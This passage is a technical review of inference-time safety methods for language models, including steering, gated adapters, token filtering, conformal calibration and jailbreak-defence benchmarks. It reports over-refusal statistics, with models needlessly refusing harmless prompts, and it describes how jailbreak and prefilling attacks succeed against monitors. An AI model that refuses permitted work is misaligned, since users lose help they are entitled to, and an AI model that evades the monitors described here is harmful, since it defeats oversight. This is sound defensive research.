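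Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and every harmless prompt in the sample has a state of the form $(a, 0)$. Then $P$ keeps only the second number. If a harmful prompt has the state $(3, 2)$, the system learns to turn $(0, 2)$ into $r$. A new harmless prompt with the state $(3, 0.1)$ then receives 5% of $r$, while a more unusual one with the state $(3, 1)$ receives half of it. The protection for harmless answers therefore depends on how well the sample covers harmless prompts.

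In Sheng and colleagues' tests, AlphaSteer made models refuse jailbreaks more reliably than earlier steering methods did and largely preserved the models' other abilities. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that AlphaSteer's matrix has enough parameters to overfit a small sample. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has about 16.8 million parameters per layer, while their own classifier has 4,097.

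### Steering towards a constructive answer

CAST and AlphaSteer both push the model towards refusal. *ALTSTEER* adds a second vector that pushes it towards an explanation or a safer alternative. The method computes this vector by prompting a model to refuse the same requests with and without a reason and an alternative, and taking the average difference in hidden states. It then removes the part that lies along the refusal vector.

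The system starts mainly with refusal and gradually shifts to the alternative. At token $i$ of an answer with a maximum length of $T$ tokens, the strengths are

$$\lambda_{\text{ref}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{ref}}^{(0)}\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

For Llama 3.1, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1.0, with $T$ set to 512. By token 128, the refusal strength has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative strength has risen to 1.5. A typical answer opens with "I can't provide" and, after about 25 tokens, turns to what the model can offer.

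Across four sets of harmful prompts, the share of the Llama model's answers that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but answers that offered an alternative and also contained harmful information rose from about 2% to 13% of the total. These figures leave out answers that simply complied. Steering only towards alternatives produced harmful information more often, while steering only towards refusal produced less of it but rarely produced an alternative. The Qwen2.5 model, which already gave constructive refusals, gained almost nothing.

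The gate decides only once, at the end of the prompt. It opens if the hidden state there points on average in the direction of refusal, so it detects whether the model is already likely to refuse. This protects harmless answers well, and the Llama model's mathematics scores barely changed. But the gate will often stay closed when a disguised request is about to get a harmful answer, because the hidden state is then unlikely to point towards refusal. Refusals on AdvBench fell slightly, from 93.5% to 92.3%. The method mostly improves refusals that the model would have given anyway, so an operator who wants to stop harmful compliance needs a different gate.

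### Changing only the output weights

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, leave the layers alone and change the final step, where the model turns its last hidden state into token scores. Their system, SafeSwitch, adds trained weights $W_R$ to the output matrix $W$ when the risk score exceeds 0.5:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big((W + W_R)\,h\big)$$

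Softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Since the layers stay the same, the model can keep using its stored results for earlier tokens.

The risk score is the estimated probability that the request is harmful multiplied by the estimated probability that the model will comply. If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.27 and the system doesn't intervene, because the model will probably refuse on its own. In the main tests, the system estimated compliance after the model had written three tokens. Those tokens give it some evidence about the particular answer, but a decision made at that point can't account for the answer becoming harmful later.

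Han and colleagues trained the extra weights on refusals with explanations, and then compared the same weights always on and gated. For Llama 3.1, the percentages were:

| Setting | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 73.5 | 32.6 |
| Extra weights always on | 2.3 | 36.5 | 17.2 |
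| Extra weights gated | 6.6 | 62.5 | 30.6 |

The gate preserved most of the safety gain and avoided most of the harm to other answers. But the weights were trained on refusals, so leaving them on all the time is a poor substitute for fine-tuning that also includes ordinary conversations. In the test, the harmful requests came from a benchmark that had also supplied training examples. When Han and colleagues trained the weights only on a different benchmark, the gated model obeyed 29.6% of the requests.

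Much of the remaining error came from the gate. It sometimes wrongly flagged questions about historical events or war games, and it missed harmful requests hidden among harmless ones.

### Mixing in a small safety expert

A second model can supply the safer probabilities. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026) present NGSD, a system that runs a small safety-trained expert alongside the base model. The expert is a related model, for example one with a billion parameters beside an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the expert with the method of Qi and colleagues, which teaches a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer. One expert can serve several larger models if they all split text into the same tokens.

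NGSD treats disagreement between the two models as a sign of risk. At each step it calculates

$$I_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|p_{\text{base}}(y) - p_{\text{exp}}(y)\big|, \qquad v_t = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)v_{t-1} + I_t$$

The disagreement $I_t$ is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. The total $v_t$ adds it up over time, while a fraction $1/\tau$ of the earlier total leaks away at each step. When $v_t$ reaches a threshold, NGSD chooses the next token using

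$$\tilde{p}(y) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{base}}(y) + \alpha\,p_{\text{exp}}(y)$$

and resets the total. Otherwise it takes the base model's most probable token.

For example, suppose $\tau$ is 4, the threshold is 1 and the disagreement stays at 0.3. The total rises through 0.30, 0.53, 0.69, 0.82, 0.92 and 0.99 to 1.04, so the gate opens at the seventh token. If the disagreement stays at 0.2, the total never exceeds 0.8 and the gate never opens. The software has both distributions before it chooses a token, so NGSD, unlike SafeRI, can change the current token.

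A small model's predictions also differ from a larger one's on matters unrelated to safety, such as the next step of a calculation. NGSD limits the damage from these differences by having the base model rate the prompt before it starts the answer. The ratings cover how dangerous the topic is, how practical the requested detail is, whether the request is an attempt to evade safeguards and whether it names a real target. A high combined rating sets $\alpha$ to 0.9 for the whole answer, and a low one sets it to 0.1.

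Suppose the base model gives "First" a probability of 0.60 and "I", which would begin a refusal, 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.02 and 0.80. If the expert's weight, $\alpha$, is 0.9, the combined probabilities are 0.73 for "I" and 0.08 for "First". If $\alpha$ is 0.1, they are 0.13 for "I" and 0.54 for "First". The gate may therefore open repeatedly without changing the output if a disguised request receives a low risk rating.

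NGSD worked best on Vicuna, an older 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training. It cut the success rates of three automated jailbreak methods from between 76% and 96% to between 2% and 6%. When the attacker supplied the first 10 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from about 67% to between 4% and 8%. SafeDecoding, an earlier method that mixes probabilities without a gate, stopped nearly all of the automated jailbreaks but gave almost no protection when the attacker supplied the start of the answer. SafeDecoding also lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on school mathematics from 81.5% to 68.7%, while NGSD lowered it to 78.8%.

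False refusals increased in Shen and colleagues' results, although they describe the outcome as safer output without more false refusals. On a set of harmless prompts that look malicious, the share that Vicuna answered fell from 79.2% to 65.0%. For Qwen3, which already resisted most of the attacks, it fell from 60.0% to 45.1%.

The evidence for this particular gate is also weaker than it looks. In tests at a threshold of 1, the leaking total was far safer than an ordinary moving average. But a moving average with the same $\tau$ equals the total divided by $\tau$ until the first reset. The average can't exceed 1, so its gate practically never opens at that threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the three jailbreak methods succeeded 0% to 2% of the time with the total and 0% to 14% with the average.

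Changing token probabilities can also keep an answer from ending properly. Shen and colleagues found that such methods sometimes made a model keep repeating "I cannot fulfill your request", because boosting refusal words disturbed the probability of the token that ends the answer. They added a rule that detects a refusal and then allows at most 128 more tokens.

### SafeRI's safety adapter

An adapter can learn to do something more specific than generally push the model towards refusal. Ma and colleagues trained SafeRI's adapter to take over when an answer is about to become unsafe and finish it safely.

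Each training example has four parts: the user's prompt $q$, a safe opening $u$, a short transition statement $b$ and a safe continuation $s$. Ma and colleagues started from unsafe answers in SPA-VL, a public dataset of questions about images. They used language models to find the point where each answer turned unsafe and discard everything after it. A stronger model then wrote the transition and the safe continuation. For instance, an answer could explain how companies reimburse expenses, stop just before advising the user to submit false claims, say "I should stop here", and then explain how companies prevent fraud.

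Training has two separate stages, and the base model stays frozen in both. The first trains only the recogniser, SafeRI's risk monitor:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} \log p_\psi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the recogniser's weights, $M$ is the set of labelled positions, and $a_t$ is 1 just before the danger and 0 at the other labelled positions. The second stage trains only the adapter's weights, $\phi$:

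$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log p_{\theta,\phi}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the frozen model and $S$ contains only the tokens of $b$ and $s$. The prompt and the opening serve as context, but the loss ignores them. Without this mask, the adapter would also learn to write the openings of answers that were heading towards harm. Keeping the stages separate prevents the text-writing loss from changing what the recogniser detects.

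The recogniser and the adapter together amount to less than 0.1% of the size of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The recogniser has 8,194 parameters, made up of two weights for each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, plus two constants. The adapter has 6,062,080 parameters, spread over the middle five layers.

### When the adapter changes what the recogniser reads

The recogniser is trained on the base model's hidden states, but once the adapter is on, the recogniser reads states that the adapter has altered. Its scores determine whether the eight-token window is extended, so an error could turn the adapter off too early or leave it on too long. Ma and colleagues tested the recogniser separately on prewritten answers, which doesn't show how accurate it is while the model generates text with the adapter on.

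Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge the same mismatch in their steering method, where each layer's classifier reads states that earlier layers have already steered. They argue that a state already pushed towards safety gets a lower score and so weaker steering, and they measured all their results under these conditions. SafeRI's overall results also include any effect of the mismatch, but they can't show whether the gate closes at the right time. Developers could also train the recogniser on states from text written with the adapter on. Alternatively, they could calculate the score in a second forward pass with the adapter off, which would roughly double the computation while the gate is open.

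The adapter's one-token delay causes a smaller mismatch. In training, the transition directly follows the safe opening, but in use the base model may already have written the first risky token. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they trained both parts on fixed texts and suggest training them together on answers the running system generates.

### Why closing the gate does not restore the original answer

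The adapter's words stay in the answer after the gate closes. Suppose a false alarm interrupts the answer to the accountant's question about detecting embezzlement, and the adapter writes eight tokens, beginning with "I should stop here", before the gate closes. The base model must then continue from those words, so it will probably finish the refusal and leave the accountant's question only partly answered.

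The model's stored results for those eight tokens can also carry the adapter's influence. If the software keeps them, they continue to affect later tokens after the adapter is turned off. Recomputing them with the base weights would remove this effect but leave the words in place. To recover the answer the base model would have written, the system would have to go back to the point before the adapter started and continue without it, which requires some way of recognising that the risk prediction was wrong.

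## Choosing the threshold at which to intervene

Lowering the risk threshold catches more harmful answers that would otherwise get through, but it also causes more false alarms, which can permanently change harmless answers.

If the risk scores are accurate probabilities, an operator can calculate the threshold from the damage each mistake does. Suppose an unnecessary intervention does damage $a$ and an unsafe answer does damage $b$. At risk $r$, intervening is worthwhile when

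$$r\,b > (1-r)\,a, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad r > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If an unsafe answer is nine times as bad as a needless interruption, the threshold is a predicted risk of 0.1. This calculation assumes that the intervention always works, and it ignores the option of waiting for more text. It also needs risk scores that are accurate on the service's own traffic. An operator without such scores has to start from measured error rates.

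### Why most alarms can be false

In Ma and colleagues' paired test on XSTest prompts, SafeRI's monitor flagged the opening of an answer if any token scored above 0.8. It caught 92.0% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of its alarms were right. Because safe and unsafe openings were equally common, these figures determine the false-alarm rate $f$:

$$0.885 = \frac{0.920}{0.920 + f}, \qquad f \approx 0.1195$$

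The monitor wrongly flagged about 12% of the safe openings. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were unsafe, then at the same rates it would catch 92 of them and wrongly flag about 1,183 of the 9,900 safe answers. Only 92 of about 1,275 alarms, or 7%, would be correct.

Ordinary traffic should be easier for the monitor than this test, because XSTest prompts are either dangerous or written to look dangerous. If the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic were 0.1%, the monitor would wrongly flag about 10 answers in the same example, and 90% of its alarms would be right. The paired test doesn't show which false-alarm rate is closer to the real one on ordinary traffic. On two test sets rich in risky requests, Ma and colleagues classed only 4% to 8% of the gate's first activations as false alarms, but that share would rise on traffic with fewer risky requests.

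*StepShield* (2026) includes the same calculation for a language model that judges the behaviour of AI agents. The judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In the test set, where 8.1% of runs were rogue, about 60% of its alarms were right. If only 1% of runs were rogue, 15% of its alarms would be right. A simpler detector caught 86% of rogue runs but also flagged 78% of harmless ones, so only 9% of its alarms in the test set were right.

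*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour, also assumes that about 8% of cases are bad. Its lenient standard requires a useful monitor to miss at most 25% of bad cases and be right in at least 70% of its alarms. None of the tested models balanced the two kinds of error well enough for reliable use. The 8% is uncertain because it is the share of user requests that are malicious, not the share of model behaviour that is unethical.

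A gate that checks every token also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check of a safe answer had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 200 tokens would be $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or 18%. Scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the real figure is usually lower, but operators still need to measure false alarms per answer, not per token. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that a safe answer triggers an alarm at any step.

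### Rejecting tokens that make a safe ending unlikely

Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding so that they could limit this probability mathematically. Let $s_t$ be the base model's chance of a safe ending after token $t$. The system samples only tokens for which $s_t$ is at least $c$:

$$p_c(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/Z & \text{if } s_t \geq c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

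Here $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens, so dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1. Requiring the probability of a safe ending to be at least $c$ is the same as limiting the risk to at most $1-c$, so raising $c$ makes the system intervene more.

In the earlier example, the next word was "However" with probability 0.2, and the chance of a safe ending was 0.15 after "However" and 0.90 after other words. With a threshold of $c = 0.3$, the system rejects "However" and divides the other words' probabilities by 0.8, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The chance of a safe ending rises from 0.75 to 0.90. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among distributions that exclude every token below the threshold, this rule produces the one closest to the base model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

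If the values of $s_t$ are exact, filtering can't make a safe ending less likely, because it removes only the worst options, and every permitted prefix has a probability of at least $c$ of ending safely. In practice, the software draws one token and checks it. If that token fails, the software draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest score if none passes.

### A limit on unnecessary interventions

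The filter intervenes unnecessarily when $s_t$ drops below $c$ during an answer that would have ended safely. To limit how often this happens, Einbinder and colleagues start with a single prompt. Let $p$ be the chance of a safe answer before the first token, and define

$$R_t = \frac{1-s_t}{s_t}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(y_{1:t} \mid \text{unsafe ending})}{P(y_{1:t} \mid \text{safe ending})}$$

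The two expressions are equal by Bayes' rule. $R_t$ starts at 1 and rises when the text so far is more typical of answers that end unsafely.

Across all of the base model's answers, $s_t$ is a martingale, which means that its expected next value equals its current value. If we look only at answers that end safely, $s_t$ tends to rise, but $R_t$ is a martingale. Each new token $y$ multiplies $R_t$ by a ratio of two probabilities, and the average of that ratio over safe answers is

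$$\sum_y P(y \mid \text{safe})\,\frac{P(y \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(y \mid \text{safe})} = \sum_y P(y \mid \text{unsafe}) = 1$$

where every probability also depends on the text so far. In the "However" example, $p$ is 0.75, so $R_t$ becomes 17 after "However" and 1/3 after other words. Only 4% of the answers that end safely contain "However" at this point, and the average is $0.04 \times 17 + 0.96 \times 1/3 = 1$.

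Statisticians call $R_t$ a test martingale because it never falls below 0, starts at 1 and measures evidence against a hypothesis, here that the answer will end safely. Ville's inequality states that such a quantity ever reaches a level $k$ with probability at most $1/k$. Since $s_t$ is below $c$ exactly when $R_t$ is above $\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$, it follows that

$$P(s_t < c \text{ at some token} \mid \text{safe ending}) \leq \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

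With $c = 0.3$, the limit in the example is 14%, while the filter interrupts only the 4% of safe answers that contain "However".

For a whole service, the limit has to cover prompts with different safe rates $p(x)$. Prompts that usually get safe answers contribute more of the safe answers, so the average gives each prompt a weight proportional to $p(x)$. This weight cancels the $p(x)$ in the denominator:

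$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{p}\cdot\frac{1-p(x)}{p(x)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

where $p$ is now the overall share of safe answers. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations, the base model's answers were safe 84% of the time. The filter would then interrupt at most 2.1% of safe answers at $c = 0.1$ and 8.2% at $c = 0.3$.

Counting gives the same limit. Of 1,000 answers, 840 are safe and 160 unsafe. With $c = 0.3$, the chance of a safe ending at the moment of an alarm is below 0.3, so on average fewer than 30% of alarms are unnecessary. The other 70% or more must come from the 160 unsafe answers, so there can be at most about 229 alarms. At most 69 of them are unnecessary, or 8.2% of the safe answers.

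The counting argument also shows that most alarms can be right even when harm is rare. With exact forecasts and $c = 0.3$, more than 70% of alarms are right, however rare unsafe answers are. SafeRI's monitor could be right in only 7% of its alarms because a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% risk on ordinary traffic.

Limits for individual prompts can differ greatly from the overall limit. If half the prompts had a safe rate of 0.98 and the other half 0.70, the overall rate would be 0.84. At $c = 0.3$, the limit would be 0.9% for the first half and 18% for the second.

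### Calibrating the threshold on held-out answers

A trained monitor only estimates $s_t$, so the proof may not hold when the estimate is wrong. If the monitor gave a low score to every mention of fake expense reports, the filter would interrupt most answers to the accountant's question about detecting embezzlement, whatever the formula allowed. Einbinder and colleagues' monitor had an expected calibration error between 0.13 and 0.20, depending on the dataset and the part of the answer.

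The developers therefore set the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that turns scores of unknown accuracy into a rule with a known error rate. The base model answers new prompts, and the developers keep only the safe answers. For each one, they record the monitor's lowest estimate of $s_t$ across its tokens. The filter would have interrupted that answer exactly when this estimate was below $c$.

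On HH-RLHF, about 860 of 1,000 held-out answers were safe. To interrupt at most 5% of safe answers, the developers take the lowest estimate from each of these 860, sort them, and set $c$ to the 43rd smallest. If a new safe answer comes from the same source, its lowest estimate is equally likely to take any of the 861 positions in the combined list, so the chance that it falls below $c$ is at most 43/861, or 4.99%.

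This method works for any monitor, however inaccurate, but a poor monitor gives some safe answers very low scores, so $c$ must be lower and more unsafe text gets through. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, the share of safe answers that the filter interrupted closely matched the chosen limit.

The calibration answers and future answers must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new base model or a different mix of users can violate this condition, so the operator would have to recalibrate. The guarantee also covers only the average across all safe answers. If a group such as security researchers receives a tenth of the safe answers, a service that interrupts 5% overall could interrupt half of that group's.

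### Few false alarms but little extra safety

Einbinder and colleagues varied the limit on unnecessary interventions. These are their results on HH-RLHF, in percent:

| Limit | Answers left unchanged | Safe answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 50.0 |
| 25 | 63.6 | 89.5 | 47.5 |
| 45 | 44.2 | 93.5 | 45.0 |
| 65 | 31.4 | 96.0 | 43.0 |
| 85 | 12.8 | 96.0 | 42.0 |

At a limit of 5%, answers were no safer than the base model's, 84% of which were safe. On BeaverTails, even a limit of 25% brought no improvement. The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the standard errors were about 3.5 points and the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

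At 5%, the filter seems to have changed most of the unsafe answers without improving the results. It changed about 17% of all answers, and safe ones could account for only about 4 points of that. The other 13 points must be unsafe answers, out of the 16% that were unsafe. The changes probably didn't help because $c$ also determines which replacements the filter accepts. If $c$ is 0.1, the filter accepts a token that leaves only a 15% chance of a safe ending. A system with a separate intervention, such as SafeRI's adapter or a fixed refusal, can intervene only on strong evidence of danger and still make a large change.

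Rejecting a single token can be enough to make an answer safe. When asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the base model warned against tampering with them "without permission" and then gave step-by-step instructions. With the filter, the model wrote "without authorization" instead and went on to advise against tampering. But an unnecessary intervention can make an answer less safe. When a user asked about petrol bombs, the base model declined and suggested legal alternatives, while the filtered answer began to describe how people make them.

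### Comparison with methods that adjust every token

Einbinder and colleagues compared their filter with three other methods, all using the same monitor. Controlled decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by $\exp(\lambda s_t)$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. CARDS accepts or rejects candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores and raising its target during the answer. ARGS adds a multiple of the score to each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. All three changed every answer, whereas the filter left many unchanged.

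At similar levels of safety, the filter's answers stayed closest in meaning to the base model's. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but had no advantage on a third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

The filter should also tolerate errors in the scores, because an error has an effect only if it moves a token across the threshold. With $c = 0.3$, if an error lowers a token's score from 0.9 to 0.8, the token stays available with the same relative probability. Controlled decoding with $\lambda = 10$ would cut that token's weight by 63%.

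To test this, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the scores, with a standard deviation up to twice that of the scores within an answer. The filter produced a higher share of safe answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. But it was also ahead on all three datasets without noise, and noise didn't consistently reduce its share of safe answers by less than it reduced controlled decoding's. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the largest amount of noise reduced the filter's share from 93.5% to 87.5%, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5%. The test also used limits of 45% to 85% on unnecessary interventions, and Einbinder and colleagues advise against the highest of these.

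The same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model labelled the monitor's training answers and judged the final results, so the filter could have learned the model's mistakes without the final evaluation revealing them. The model's judgments matched those of Einbinder and colleagues on 256 of 280 answers (91.4%), although they had refined its instructions by checking its judgments by hand. Using the same model for both tasks probably affects the size of the measured safety gain more than the ranking of the four methods, since all four used the same monitor.

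### Limiting missed attacks instead

An operator who is more worried about attacks can calibrate the threshold on harmful conversations. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does this to defend against attackers who work towards a harmful request over several turns. The system scores each reply before the user sees it and ends the conversation if the score is too low. Some versions use only a jailbreak classifier. Others also measure how far the reply is from the five most similar replies in a collection of harmless conversations.

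To calibrate the threshold, developers need attack conversations labeled to show where the first harmful reply occurs. They choose the least strict threshold that ends enough of these conversations in time. To promise that they will stop a share $\gamma$ of future attacks, they must stop at least $(n+1)\gamma$ of the $n$ calibration attacks. For example, a promise of 90% requires stopping 376 of 416.

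With only 15 attacks, a 90% guarantee requires stopping all of them. A 95% guarantee would require stopping 15.2, more than the 15 available, so the only valid threshold is one that ends every conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the guarantee held with as few as 15 attacks, and 60 attacks gave results close to those with 416.

This guarantee doesn't limit false refusals, so its value depends on how well the scores distinguish attacks from harmless conversations. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used human-written attack prompts against a model instructed to comply with harmful requests. At thresholds that ended 5% of harmless conversations, Conf-Guard missed 47.2% of attacks, while the best existing classifier missed 56.2%. At that threshold, Conf-Guard was formally guaranteed to stop only 44.5% of attacks. A stronger guarantee would have required a stricter threshold and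 probably caused more false refusals.

The guarantee requires conversations to be exchangeable, though the turns within a conversation can depend on one another. New attack methods can violate that condition. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others, the guarantee usually held but failed for some classifiers. Calibrating on safe answers is less prone to this problem, because ordinary users have no reason to look for ways around the monitor.

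### Tuning SafeRI's threshold and window

Intervening more often does not always make a system safer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports tests on three models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Blocking more answers consistently reduced successful attacks, but asking a model to rewrite more of them had less predictable effects. With plain harmful requests, frequent intervention could sharply increase over-refusal even when little harmful compliance remained to correct.

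Ma and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern when they tried five thresholds for SafeRI on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. They averaged the scores on five benchmarks, four for safety and one for general ability with images, and measured the change from the base model's average.

| Risk threshold | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | −1.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.48 |
| 0.7 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | +1.46 |
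| 0.9 | +0.89 |

At a threshold of 0, the adapter is on from the second token, which is almost the same as leaving it always on. Higher thresholds reduce needless intervention, but a threshold of 0.9 probably also prevents some useful corrections. Most of the improvement comes between 0.7 and 0.8, which suggests the best setting could differ on other traffic.

They also varied the window $K$, the number of tokens for which the adapter stays on after a warning. The table shows how many points each setting moved the average scores from those of the base model.

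| Window | Change in safety | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | +2.28 | −2.85 |
| 8 tokens | +2.32 | −0.21 |
| 12 tokens | −0.02 | −0.78 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that a short window can end a correction too early and a long one can disturb an answer that is already safe. That doesn't easily explain why a 12-token window brought no safety gain, since keeping the same adapter on throughout generation raised the safety score by 2.85 points. It also doesn't explain why the shortest window reduced general ability the most. The pattern may partly reflect chance or the particular test questions.

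Choosing the settings on the same benchmarks that measure the final result makes that result look better than it would on new data. Here the same five benchmarks served both purposes, and the gain of 1.46 at a threshold of 0.8 is the one reported in the main results. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues chose Conf-Guard's scoring method on separate validation conversations before testing it.

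Picking the best window inflates its score more when scores vary more by chance. Across three training runs of SafeRI at its chosen settings, the standard deviation was 0.12 points for safety and 0.59 for general ability. If three windows were equally good, picking the best of three results would inflate the safety score by about 0.1 points on average, or the general score by about 0.5. Random variation between training runs is therefore too small to explain the safety gain of 2.32 points, but it is large enough that the true loss of general ability could be greater than the 0.21 points in the table.

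Repeated training runs don't show whether the settings suit only these benchmarks or this model. Ma and colleagues report tuning the settings only on the 9-billion-parameter model. On three other models, the safety gains were 0.71, 0.78 and 1.16 points, at most half the gain on the tuned model. Those models may respond less well to the method, but their results are a better guide to what an operator could expect without retuning.

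## Designing a fair test of the two approaches

A gated system and a fine-tuned model usually differ in what the safety change does, when it applies and how much effort went into tuning it. A fair test separates these differences. The tester chooses the systems and measures and sets aside data for tuning before running the final test. The base model, system prompt and sampling settings stay the same throughout.

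### Choosing the comparators

Comparing each approach with the unmodified base model shows what its safety change adds or removes. Without this comparison, a reader can't tell whether the change caused a needless refusal or the base model would have refused anyway.

Only a comparison between the gated system and the same safety module left on for every token isolates the effect of gating. The module has the same weights and training data in both cases, so any difference in results comes from when it is on.

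*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) provides an example from outside safety by steering a model towards saying that some mathematics problems have no solution. With the steering always on, the model gave up on many problems it could have solved. When a probe switched the steering on only at selected tokens, the model did this much less often and still recognised many of the unsolvable problems.

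Comparing a gated module with the same module always on can't show that gating beats fine-tuning, because a module built for occasional use, such as SafeRI's adapter, may work badly when applied constantly. The test therefore also needs a model competently fine-tuned for constant use, at several strengths of fine-tuning, with ordinary conversations in the training data. Ma and colleagues compared SafeRI with the base model, the always-on adapter and DPO, but reported only one DPO result per model.

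A gate that opens at random, as often as the real one, is a useful additional control. If the random gate performs just as well, the monitor's timing contributes nothing.

### Choosing the measures

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Harmful requests that end in a harmful answer |
| Total over-refusal | Harmless requests that the user sees refused, whichever part of the system refuses |
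| Ordinary ability | Scores on tests unrelated to safety |
| Similarity to the base model | Answers to harmless prompts that stay identical, or close in meaning |
| False activations | Activations in answers that the base model would have finished safely |
| Harm shown before the gate acts | Harmful tokens the user sees before the intervention takes effect |

The tester can identify false activations by running the base model alone with the same random draws and checking how each flagged answer ends. When Ma and colleagues counted SafeRI's false activations, they did not count an activation as false if the request was clearly harmful, even though the base model might have gone on to refuse. Their count can therefore miss some unnecessary interventions.

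The test also needs a baseline for measuring similarity, because two runs of the base model with different random draws produce different answers. A safety change matters only to the extent that it alters answers more than this random variation does.

Monitors with similar detection rates can differ greatly in how quickly they detect harm. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a monitor called ToRA and compares versions of it at thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of safe answers. The main version caught 83.6% of unsafe answers, with a median delay of 5 tokens after the harm began. An earlier version, trained without labels for where the harm starts, caught 85.0% but had a median delay of 25 tokens.

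Timing tests also need answers that turn harmful at different points. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that harm begins near the start of most unsafe answers in existing test sets, so its own benchmark includes answers with a long safe opening. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers. Two other monitors often flagged an answer before that token, which the paper interprets as premature. But these answers did turn unsafe, so the early flags could also be good predictions. A test can distinguish the two only by checking whether the monitors also flag safe answers with similar openings.

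### Total refusals and added refusals

Several parts of a system can refuse a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the provider's input filter, the model's own refusals and the output filter. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the provider's filter blocked three of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts (1.2%), and the model itself refused one (0.4%). A test that counted only the model's refusals would miss three of these four prompts.

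Zhang and colleagues' results for Any-Depth Alignment, which checks an answer by reinserting the tokens that open the assistant's turn, can be misread in a similar way. On XSTest, they report an over-refusal rate of 14.0% for the base model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 0.4% for the probe. The 0.4% counts only the probe's own flags. The probe can only stop answers, so users still receive the base model's needless refusals.

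If the base model refuses a share $b$ of harmless prompts, the probe flags a share $f$, and a share $o$ falls into both groups, the user sees a total of

$$T = b + f - o$$

With $b$ at 14.0% and $f$ at 0.4%, the total is between 14.0% and 14.4%. The version without a probe has a reported rate of 6.2%, so its total is between 14.0% and 20.2%.

The same table gives 12.8% for deep alignment, the fine-tuning method of Qi and colleagues. If this is a total, the fine-tuned model refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than either the base model or the system with the probe. Zhang and colleagues write that deep alignment substantially increases over-refusal, a general claim that these Gemma 2 figures don't support. They tested deep-aligned versions of only two models, Gemma 2 and Llama 2, and elsewhere they link the increase specifically to Llama 2.

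The table's figures are probably totals, because they are labelled as refusal rates and the base and deep-aligned models both have a rate of 1.5% on a set of factual questions. The paper's description of the method leaves some doubt, because it defines deep alignment's over-refusal as the increase over the base model. If the table reports that increase, the total for Gemma 2 would be 26.8%.

Added refusals are still worth reporting, because they show how often the gate makes the model refuse a prompt it would otherwise have answered. For a fine-tuned model, the tester should count both added and removed refusals. If the refusal rate on 250 prompts falls from 14.0% to 12.8%, the number of refusals drops from 35 to 32, but training may have removed three refusals and added none, or removed 20 and added 17.

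### Comparing curves instead of single points

Changing a gated system's threshold changes its balance between harmful answers and needless refusals, as does changing the training strength of a fine-tuned model. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that results from all its training configurations lay close to a single line, with more helpful models tending to be less safe ($R^2 = 0.77$). A single fine-tuned model therefore represents only one of the possible trade-offs.

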